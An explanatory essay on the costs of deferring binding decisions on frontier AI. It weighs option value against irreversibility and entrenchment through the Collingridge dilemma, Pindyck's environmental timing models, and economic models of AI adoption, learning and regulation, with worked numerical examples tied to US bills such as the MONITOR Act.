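# The accumulating costs of deferring hard decisions on frontier AI

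## What it means to defer a decision on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarising case law or planning a chemistry experiment, while a specialised system does a single job, such as reading X-rays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped shape, focuses on the most capable general-purpose systems.

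The frontier moves, so a law has to define frontier AI by criteria rather than list products, and lawmakers have chosen different criteria. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a US federal draft with two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The federal draft counted a company as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. The state laws apply a revenue test only to a narrower class of "large" frontier developers. A small start-up with a very capable model could therefore be a frontier developer under the state laws but not under the federal draft.

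Deferral means postponing a binding decision that a government could take now. A binding decision is one that a government can enforce: a rule, a prohibition, a licence requirement or a treaty duty. A company's promise to test its models does not count, even if it is sincere.

The example throughout is a rule that no company may release a new frontier model until a government body has approved it. This is a live proposal in the United States, where Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime, with independent verification organisations checking the models. The bill is not law, but the rule is a useful example whether or not the bill passes, because it is easy to picture the different ways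 a government might fail to adopt the rule or adopt it late.

### Four things that people call delay

The simplest way to defer the approval rule is never to vote on it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. A crowded calendar is enough to cause this kind of delay, without anyone having to argue for it or sign their name to it. The consequences may still be serious. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, pointed to social media as a field where congressional inaction had left companies to regulate themselves. He was arguing for his own legislation, but the precedent is a fair one to raise.

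Alternatively, a legislature can pass the rule and then postpone the date it takes effect, as legislatures have already done with some AI laws. This is better than having no law, because companies know roughly what is coming and can prepare. But until that date, a company can still legally release a model without approval. A long lead time in the original text has much the same effect. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, a rival draft in the House, would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI advances.

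A government can also ask companies to act without requiring them to. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, as Roll Call reported. This comes close to the approval rule, since officials look at a model before its public release, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's existing approach. But under a voluntary scheme a company may decline the review, or release the model even if the reviewers object. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations made this complaint in a letter to the Senate's leaders, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

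Finally, a government can equip itself to act and then hold back. For the approval rule, that would mean hiring assessors, settling on tests and giving an agency the legal right to demand results, while leaving the approval requirement itself switched off until some agreed trigger. Several American bills of 2026 have something of this shape:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The duty on developers is binding, but the decision to shut anything down stays open.
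- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. A press release from Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development deliberately.
- The FRONTIER Act, in its July version, combined audits and incident reports with an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart".

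A government that is building the capacity to act can look the same from outside as one that is doing nothing, because in both cases companies release models without approval. But the first can act sooner once it decides to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, notes that the framework relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors, none of which yet existed. Building them would take years. If Congress required approval tomorrow, the office responsible would probably face the same shortage and have few people qualified to review models.

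Some of what looks like a choice to wait is a lack of state capacity, meaning the staff, information, legal powers and money that a government needs to make and enforce a decision. The institute also worried that there may be a period with no working law, because Congress can displace states' AI laws with a single vote, while the federal machinery to replace them takes years to set up.

### What waiting can preserve and what it can cost

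The respectable case for deferral rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket is buying option value. A government that delays the approval rule may likewise be able to write a better one later, when it understands which tests predict harm. Economists have worked out when such waiting is worthwhile.

The value of the option depends on irreversibility, meaning how hard it is to undo a choice or its effects later. With frontier AI, both restricting a model and allowing its release can have effects that are hard to undo. A legislature can repeal an approval rule, but companies will not recover what they spent on complying with it, and the public will not get back the months it spent waiting for a useful model. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's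 weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may keep a copy, and no authority can recall them all.

Many decisions that a government could in principle reverse become hard to reverse through entrenchment, which happens when use, investment and habit make a technology hard to change or withdraw. A firm that runs its payroll, stock and invoices on one old program will keep it long after better ones appear. Suppose that hospitals and tax offices rebuild their work around a model that nobody had to approve. A later government could still pass the same approval rule that was deferred and refuse to approve the model's successor, but refusing would now disrupt the hospitals and tax offices.

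That extra cost of refusal is a hidden liability, meaning a future cost that deferral creates and that appears in no budget or official account. A homeowner who skips roof repairs for ten years has a healthy bank balance and no record of the rot in the rafters. The option value that waiting preserves is not recorded either. An official who wants to weigh the two has no figures for either one, and the side with the more vivid story can easily win the argument.

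### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of this tension in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, a society can still steer a technology but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

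Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but cities, jobs and other industries depended on the car as it was. Collingridge called this interdependence entrenchment. To change one mature technology, a society has to change many others along with it.

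Collingridge had little faith that better forecasting would help. He thought that people make decisions about a new technology in ignorance, without even a complete list of the possible outcomes, so they cannot calculate expected gains. His remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they correct it. He regarded "keep your future options open" as the same advice. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features that he thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing and the US space shuttle.

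Collingridge's test applies to the release of a model as much as to the approval rule, so "keep your options open" is not only advice to leave the rule alone. An approval rule that lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it would do fairly well on the test, and so would a release to a few thousand monitored users. Publishing a model's weights would do badly, as would an approval regime that large developers had learned to use against smaller rivals and would fight to keep.

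Croy pointed out that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge claimed, nobody can tell whether future mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy answered that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. He therefore recommended keeping some correctable options under development, without insisting that every technology be correctable. The same objection applies to AI policy. Assessors and test laboratories cost money whether or not a government ever uses them, and the case for paying for them depends on at least a rough estimate of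 how bad an unapproved release could be.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that experience refutes the starkest version of the dilemma. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, which they could do because regulators understood the pollutants even where the technology was new. Less was known about civil nuclear power, but the danger was concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. In the case of cars, however, the article counts catching up late as a success only if the systems that absorb the damage do not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

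Frontier AI fits neither case neatly. The article lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among those that societies have found hardest to manage, a phrase that fairly describes a system that can attempt almost any task on a computer. But only a few companies train such systems, so before release the conditions for control somewhat resemble those for nuclear power. They resemble them much less after release, which is perhaps the best reason for requiring approval at the moment of release.

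### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if legislatures could act instantly. The pacing problem is the separate difficulty that technology changes faster than legal institutions can. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on assessing AI policy, treats this slowness as structural and argues that it compounds the dilemma. If Congress adopted the approval rule, an agency that knew exactly what it wanted could still spend two years writing the tests and finish with good tests for models that nobody releases any more.

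Some of the lag is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* defends regulators who hold back at first, because a new technology may fizzle out and premature rules may be badly framed. Frontier AI is now unlikely to fizzle out, but premature rules for it could still be badly framed. Others would answer the pacing problem with soft law, such as standards and codes of conduct, which no court enforces. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, concedes that soft law is far from perfect but recommends it as the least bad instrument available. For the approval rule, his advice would favour something like the voluntary reviews of June 2026, which have the weakness already described.

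The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the choice between acting early and waiting for stronger evidence the "evidence dilemma", because measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the harm if capabilities jump. The 2026 edition added that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

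Both editions treat evidence as slow to arrive, and how slowly it arrives depends partly on what governments do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study the risks. It points out that calls for more evidence also served to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s.

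The source of the evidence also matters. Some comes from learning by waiting, which takes only time, as when researchers finish a study of an existing model. The rest comes from learning by doing, which happens only as companies build larger systems and more people use them. A government that puts off the approval rule in order to learn by doing also lets entrenchment continue, and some experts argue that the window for certain choices is already closing. The case for deferral therefore depends on whether waiting brings useful information faster than it removes the ability to use it.

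## Economic models of waiting when choices cannot be undone

Economists worked out when it is worth waiting for information long before anyone applied the idea to AI, beginning with decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry applied similar reasoning in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forest. Both papers concern projects that a government can carry out now or later but can never undo.

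Suppose a dam would earn $10 million in its first period. After that, with equal odds, it would either earn another $50 million or cost $40 million because the valley it flooded turned out to be precious. The expected value of building now is 10 + 25 − 20 = $15 million, so building passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the government can instead wait one period to learn which outcome is true, it gives up the first $10 million but builds only if the news is good, for an expected value of $25 million. Waiting is therefore worth $10 million more than building now, even though building now is profitable on average.

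Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the general version. Write B for the benefit in the first period, G for the later gain if the news is good (with probability p) and L for the later loss if it is bad. Then:

- building now is worth B + pG − (1 − p)L
- waiting is worth pG
- waiting is better whenever (1 − p)L is greater than B

The later gain G cancels out of the comparison because a government that waits still collects it if the news is good. A large G is therefore no reason to hurry. The decision depends only on whether the income lost by waiting is smaller than the expected loss that waiting avoids.

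Economists call the value of the information quasi-option value. It is the value of waiting for a government that expects to learn something, minus the value of waiting for one that will decide later using today's averages. For the dam, that is 25 − 5, or $20 million. Quasi-option value is never negative. The economist A. M. Freeman disputed this, but Fisher and Hanemann reply that he confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. If the dam earned $30 million in its first period, for example, the government should build at once, although the information would still be worth $20 million. Henry proved that officials who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

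The value of waiting depends on some conditions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning. Without that prospect, delay gains nothing. Fisher and Hanemann add that the information must arrive even if the project does not go ahead. Models of who learns and how examine this condition more closely.

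In the 1974 papers the irreversible act is building, so the argument favours restraining the developer. Applying it to frontier AI requires first identifying which act is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is rather like flooding the valley. If it were the only irreversible act, the 1974 result would support delaying releases but give little support for delaying rules.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

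A rule can also be an irreversible step. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) gives the example of a government forcing coal-burning power companies to install scrubbers, which clean their exhaust. If the pollution later proves harmless, nobody can recover the money spent, so it is a sunk cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the chance to avoid this cost by waiting, and so it favours adopting policies too early.

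Pindyck's other irreversibility favors acting early instead of waiting. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, and an extinct species does not return. A policy adopted today therefore has a sunk benefit, meaning that it prevents lasting harm that a later policy could not undo. Ordinary analysis also leaves out this benefit, which biases it against early action.

The approval rule for frontier models has both a sunk cost, which is whatever developers spend or forgo to comply, and a sunk benefit, which is that a dangerous model's weights never reach the public. Which effect is larger depends on the quantities involved, and Pindyck later built a small model to show how they interact.

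### Pindyck's two-period example

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) models a government that can stop emissions of a pollutant now, or wait ten years and then decide. Stopping them costs $2 billion, none of which can be recovered. Emissions are 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of harm a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollutant decays annually. In year ten, the government learns whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of harm a year from then on, with equal odds. The discount rate is 4%, so a dollar in ten years is worth about 67 cents today.

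The first step is to find what ending the pollution is worth. A ton emitted today does $20 of harm a year, but the harm fades as the ton decays and counts for less the later it comes, so its total present value is θ/(r + δ) = 20/0.06, or about $333. Multiplying by 300,000 tons gives $100 million for each year of emissions. A permanent stream of such years is worth $100 million divided by 0.04, or $2.5 billion. In one formula:

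D(θ) = Eθ / [r(r + δ)]

At $10 a ton the answer is $1.25 billion, and at $30 it is $3.75 billion.

Acting now is therefore worth 2.5 − 2 = $0.5 billion, and an ordinary analysis would say to go ahead. A government that waits will act in year ten only if the harm is high, since it would not pay $2 billion to avoid $1.25 billion of damage. Its expected benefit is

½ × 0.67 × (3.75 − 2) = $0.587 billion

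and waiting wins by $0.087 billion.

Pindyck reaches the same figure by another route, which keeps the two irreversibilities apart. He compares the opportunity cost of acting now, F_C, with what he calls the "opportunity benefit", F_B:

F_C = K(1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion

F_B = D(20)(1 − e^(−rT)) + ½D(10)e^(−rT) = 0.824 + 0.419 = $1.243 billion

Here T is the ten-year delay and e^(−rT) is the 67 cents. F_C compares paying $2 billion today for certain with a 50% chance of paying it in ten years. The first part of F_B is the harm from ten more years of emissions. The second part is the harm from emissions after year ten in the low-damage case, in which a government that waited would never act.

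Small changes to the numbers reverse the answer, as Pindyck's own variations show (in billions of dollars):

| Case | Cost of acting now | Benefit of acting now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.330 | 1.243 | 0.087 |
| Pollutant decays at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | −0.162 |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | 0.506 |
| Government can recover 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | −0.098 |

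With slower decay, the government should act now. Pindyck correctly attributes this to the greater irreversibility of the damage, but in this model, lasting damage strengthens the case for acting only because it adds up to more. Slower decay doubles the ordinary net benefit of acting now, from $0.5 billion to $1 billion. Lowering the yearly harm per ton just enough to bring total damage back to $2.5 billion, and scaling the two future values to match, returns the gain from waiting to exactly $0.087 billion.

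### The good news principle

In the third row of the table, spreading the possible harm from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40 makes the worst outcome worse, yet the gain from waiting rises almost sixfold. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the harm turns out to be high, the government will adopt the policy whether or not it waited, so the high outcome does not distinguish acting early from waiting. If the harm is low, a government that acted early has wasted $2 billion, and the lower the harm, the greater the regret. The same thing happened to G in the dam example.

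He adapted the idea from Ben Bernanke, later chair of the US Federal Reserve, who studied why firms put off building factories. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) concluded that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. The surprise that matters to a firm is bad news, which would make it regret building the factory, whereas a regulator would regret its policy if the news were good for everyone else.

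Catastrophic possibilities can still affect timing under this principle. Pindyck holds the average harm fixed at $20 while he widens the spread, but if the high outcome rises to $50 and the low one stays at $10, the average harm, and with it the current harm, rises to $30. By the same formulas, acting now then beats waiting by about $0.33 billion. This matters in arguments about AI because being very uncertain is a reason to wait in this model, while learning that the worst case is worse than we thought is usually a reason to act, since it normally raises the average as well.

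### Policies that a government can reverse or start small

The last row of the table drops the assumption that the policy's cost is entirely sunk. Suppose a government that acts now and then gets good news can cancel the policy in year ten and recover a share φ of the $2 billion. Cancelling makes sense only if φ is above 62.5%, because letting emissions resume would do $1.25 billion of damage. If φ is 90%, acting now becomes better than waiting. The break-even share is about 75%.

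This is the economic case for an approval rule that expires unless the legislature renews it, but it holds only if most of the rule's cost is recoverable. Ending the rule stops spending on assessors' salaries but does not bring back sales that a developer lost during a long review. Pindyck also observes that firms expecting a possible repeal will put off some of their spending, which keeps more of the cost recoverable. That may be harmless enough for pollution equipment, but an AI developer that expects the rule to lapse may put off the safety work the rule was meant to bring about.

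Pindyck then lets the government choose how far to cut, with each further cut costing more than the one before. If the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, the best immediate policy would cut emissions by about 36%, but waiting is better by $68 million. After waiting, the government would cut emissions by about 71% if the news was bad and by barely 1% if it was good. If the first ton costs only $1,000, acting at once is better by $76 million. Cheap first steps can therefore be worth taking even when an expensive policy is worth postponing. The same may be true of the approval rule. A legislature could postpone full licensing but require developers now to hand over test results they already have, which would cost little.

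The case for waiting looks stronger still in Pindyck's fuller models, in which the government can act at any moment and the harm keeps fluctuating, so that the uncertainty never ends. In the 1998 version the government should hold off until the harm reaches the ordinary cost-benefit threshold multiplied by γ/(γ − 1). When the harm has no upward or downward trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where σ measures how much the harm fluctuates from year to year. With a 4% discount rate and fluctuations of 20% a year, γ is 2, and so is the multiplier. The benefits of a policy would have to be twice its costs before a government should adopt it. At 40% a year they would have to be 3.7 times the costs.

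### Which irreversibility matters more

Those multipliers come entirely from one of the two irreversibilities, the sunk cost of policy. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, point out that although the damage in Pindyck's models is irreversible, its irreversibility creates no option value of its own. The models fully account for the regret of having paid for a policy that nobody needed. They also count lasting damage as a cost, but they leave out the value of keeping open the choice of having less pollution.

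*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) considers irreversible damage and irreversible investment together. A society could emit less now, in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless. In general, theory cannot settle which consideration should prevail, because the answer depends on how fast the pollutant disappears and how fast the equipment wears out, among other things. Kolstad also simulated greenhouse gas policy in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996). *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology* (Dijkstra and van Soest, 2003) summarises the result: the irreversibility of the damage was irrelevant, which suggests worrying only about investments in pollution control.

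This result stems from how Kolstad modeled irreversible damage. He represented it as a ban on negative emissions, so society could stop adding gas to the air but could not take any out. Pommeret and Prieur explain that this limit had no effect in his simulation because, even after bad news, society wanted only to emit less and never to remove gas that was already there.

Whether Kolstad's result carries over to frontier AI depends on whether a government would ever want to withdraw a model that has already been released. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the government might be content to restrict the next version, and the result could roughly hold. If the weights have been published and the government learns that the model could help someone build a weapon, it would want to recover every copy and could not. The limit would then matter immediately, and the simulation gives no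 reason to ignore it.

Pommeret and Prieur's own model gave a different answer. When controlling pollution is cheap, society can pollute somewhat more at first because it has the option to adopt a policy later. When control is expensive, that option is worth less, and society should pollute less from the start. In their calibrated version, the best level of pollution was lower than it would have been without irreversibility. They also doubted Kolstad's treatment of pollution-control equipment, since a firm that has installed it can still raise emissions by producing more. The point about expensive control seems directly relevant to AI wherever entrenchment is under way.

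Economists also disagree about the effect of uncertainty. Saphores and Carr found no simple effect when uncertainty was small, because the two irreversibilities worked in opposite directions, but concluded that when it was large enough, society should cut emissions immediately. This is nearly the reverse of the good news principle. The 1974 result also has exceptions when a government chooses how much to do as well as whether to act. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption today for consumption later.

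Measurements do not settle the matter, partly because there are few of them. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a study of improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the value people placed on being able to wait a year and learn more came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement, though the sample was only 158. No standard percentage is likely to apply to AI.

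### When the power to act may lapse

All these models share the assumption that a government that waits can still adopt the policy later at the same cost. This may be reasonable for a pollutant, but whether it holds for frontier AI is in dispute.

Pindyck did not study what happens when the power to act can disappear, but his example extends easily. The calculations that follow are an extension made here and are not his. Let q be the probability that by year ten the government can no longer adopt the policy, whether because it lacks the votes, the staff or the legal authority, or because too much depends on the activity it wants to stop. The loss matters only if the harm is high, since otherwise the government would not have acted anyway. In today's money the expected loss is

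q × ½ × 0.67 × (3.75 − 2) = $0.587 billion × q

The gain from waiting was only $0.087 billion, so waiting is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds 0.087/0.587, or roughly 15%. That is a chance of about 1.6% a year if it is spread evenly over ten years.

Waiting is worth $0.587 billion in the example, but a government that loses the power to act loses all of that value. Acting now is worth a certain $0.5 billion, so waiting is the better choice only if the risk of losing that power is low.

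A complete loss of power is also an extreme case. Perhaps more often, the policy remains possible but becomes more expensive, because hospitals and tax offices have come to rely on whatever the government wants to restrict. If the policy's cost rises by about 13% over the ten years, from $2 billion to $2.26 billion, the gain from waiting also disappears. No budget would record that increase, and a finance ministry would hardly notice it, since the cost of a policy it had not adopted would be rising by only a little over 1% a year.

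These thresholds should not be taken as estimates for AI. They change a great deal with the inputs:

- **How far apart the outcomes are.** With future harm of $0 or $40 a ton, waiting is worth so much more that it can survive a q of about 50%.
- **How soon the information arrives.** If the government learns the answer in two years instead of ten, the threshold is about 38%.
- **Whether harm and loss of power go together.** If the government loses the power to act only when the harm is high, an overall probability of about 7% is enough to make waiting a mistake. This could well happen with AI, since very wide use might make a system both more harmful and harder to restrict.

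The severity of the high-damage outcome also affects timing once there is some chance that the government will be unable to act later. The more severe the outcome, the more the government loses if it cannot act. Under the good news principle, severity made no difference to timing because the government would act on bad news sooner or later.

The information may also fail to arrive. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of being able to act later from the value of knowing more by then. In Pindyck's example, the ability to act later is worth $0.335 billion and the knowledge adds $0.251 billion. Together they exceed the $0.5 billion from acting now, but neither does alone. A government that waited ten years and learned nothing would be $0.165 billion worse off than if it had acted at the start. Even with no risk of losing the power to act, waiting is better than acting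 now only if the chance of learning the answer is at least about two in three.

### The argument for waiting on AI rules

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has applied this theory to AI most directly. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues, against the usual view of the pacing problem, that when technology runs ahead of the law, the best response is often to let the gap widen and see where problems appear. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where a company that holds one has the right, but no obligation, to make an investment later. He says regulators hold a "regulatory real option" of the same kind, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. In his view, a fair assessment of any new rule has to count the flexibility regulators would lose by adopting it.

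He also denies that waiting leaves AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, and also points to consumer protection law, product recall powers, a Federal Trade Commission investigation and court cases. He mainly objects to hurried state legislation. He thinks the federal government should handle speculative risks, and that detecting existential risks is more important than preventing them.

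Much of this is sound, though incomplete. A bad AI law would have sunk costs, and legislatures do not readily repeal their mistakes. Rinehart also openly acknowledges that the regulatory flexibility he proposes would create uncertainty for companies. Some companies want regulation because they want less uncertainty.

But an option has value only if its holder can use it, so the comparison with finance overstates the value of waiting. A company's managers can usually exercise a real option just by deciding to. A government has to assemble a majority, find the staff and withstand lawsuits, often against opponents who have grown richer in the meantime. Pindyck noted that adopting a policy involves large sunk costs "of a political nature". A financial option also usually has a stated expiry date, whereas the option to regulate may expire without anyone noticing. Rinehart's essay does not address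 how likely that is. In Pindyck's original example, a 15% chance of losing the option would be enough to defeat the case for waiting.

The existing laws are a weaker answer than one might expect from their number, because consumer protection, recalls and lawsuits mostly operate after a product has reached the public. They may be adequate for a chatbot that misleads customers, where a court can order a remedy, but they do little about published weights, which nobody can recall. Detection likewise helps only if someone has the power to act on what it finds. Rinehart also counts the flexibility that a rule would use up but not the sunk benefit of the harm avoided in the meantime. In Pindyck's example, that omission alone could change the answer.

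The same theory can support a different policy. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, treat AI regulation as an investment that contains options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A government can use the last three only once a rule is in place. Given the potential for near-existential harm, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, while monitoring the results and remaining willing to reopen their decisions. This is close to the last row of Pindyck's table, where acting early is better because the government can recover most of its money. The weakness of this approach is that someone must be willing to revise or abandon the rule, and legislatures often are not.

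Like Rinehart, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now, but in *Radical Optionality* they reject his assumption that governments will keep the option to act later without preparing for it. They argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on being ready.

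In Pindyck's example, each ten-percentage-point reduction in q that readiness achieves is worth about $59 million to a government that waits, so spending $40 million on one would be worthwhile but spending $100 million would not. An "almost unlimited" commitment is justified only if the stakes are enormous, and Winter and Bullock do assume a real possibility of a transition at least as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. On that premise, their conclusion about money is reasonable. But a government that uses up its political capital preparing to regulate may have none left when it needs to pass the rule.

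## Models of learning, competition and political influence

In Pindyck's example, news about the harm arrives in year ten whatever anyone does, and one government decides whether the pollution continues. Frontier AI differs in three ways. Some effects of an AI model may become known only after many people have used it, several companies compete to release first, and those companies may gain influence while the government waits. Economists have recently modeled each of these complications, and they reach different conclusions about delay mostly because they start from different assumptions.

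### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

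In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t quiet years the probability is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

with μ₀ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. It is still about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is μ × λ × η × the size of the loss, where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, set at one half. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first. If the yearly harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption should take about 40 years.

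That result assumes the new technology improves by 2.6% a year. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take counterintuitively longer, almost 60 years, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume harm grows along with the technology's abilities. At their 4% discount rate, the present value of a permanent harm is about 71 times its first year's amount if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. Getting stuck with the technology becomes far worse, and the benefits lost to a few years' delay are small by comparison. Under their formula, the faster-improving technology starts spreading sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but finishes later. Much of this depends on choosing a growth rate so close to the discount rate, and the result reverses in sectors where the harm is small relative to output.

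Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the harm. They may also switch in the wrong order, since disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax delays all firms without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The approval rule would be more like the uniform tax, because it holds a model back from every use at once. Approving a model for office work but not for running power stations would be closer to the sandbox.

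The case for patience explicitly assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. The justification given is that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for questions that specialists can test in private, such as whether a model can help design a weapon, but much less plausible for the effect of chatbots on schools.

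### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only when people use AI in the real world. If so, society should generally adopt AI faster, to discover the harms and respond sooner. The argument is stronger if society can reverse adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of his paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. A government that blocked all releases while it waited for evidence of such harms would give up the benefits of AI without getting that evidence.

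But learning from use does not always require everyone to use the technology. In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer can first test a system on a limited number of people. The probability that the trial produces information is (μ₁/κ)^α, where μ₁ is the number of users, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α is less than one. If α is one half, a trial with κ/4 users has a 50% chance of producing information, and one with κ/100 users has a 10% chance. The harm to other people rises in proportion to the number of users, so small trials produce more information for each unit of harm.

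Developers in this model are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are. Taxes therefore work badly, because a developer who is convinced that a system is harmless will hardly change its plans in response to a tax on harm. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule that does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first either allows the release or requires a limited trial. After a trial, it decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it.

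This is essentially the approval rule with a trial period added. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted a similar approach, the sandbox, since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced it in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a sign that AI companies will hold back a release in order to learn. However, Anthropic restricted the release voluntarily, and another company could decide not to.

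How far a trial can replace full release depends on the harm. A few thousand users may reveal that a model gives dangerous medical advice, but probably not that it polarises an electorate, because that effect may not exist until millions of people use it. Gans has the better argument about learning for harms of this kind, although the harm may be difficult to undo by the time people have learned about it.

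### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody can be sure which. People learn more as time passes and as the technology is scaled up. In each period a company chooses how far to scale it up, and it can never scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it bears less of the harm or receives a disproportionate share of the gains.

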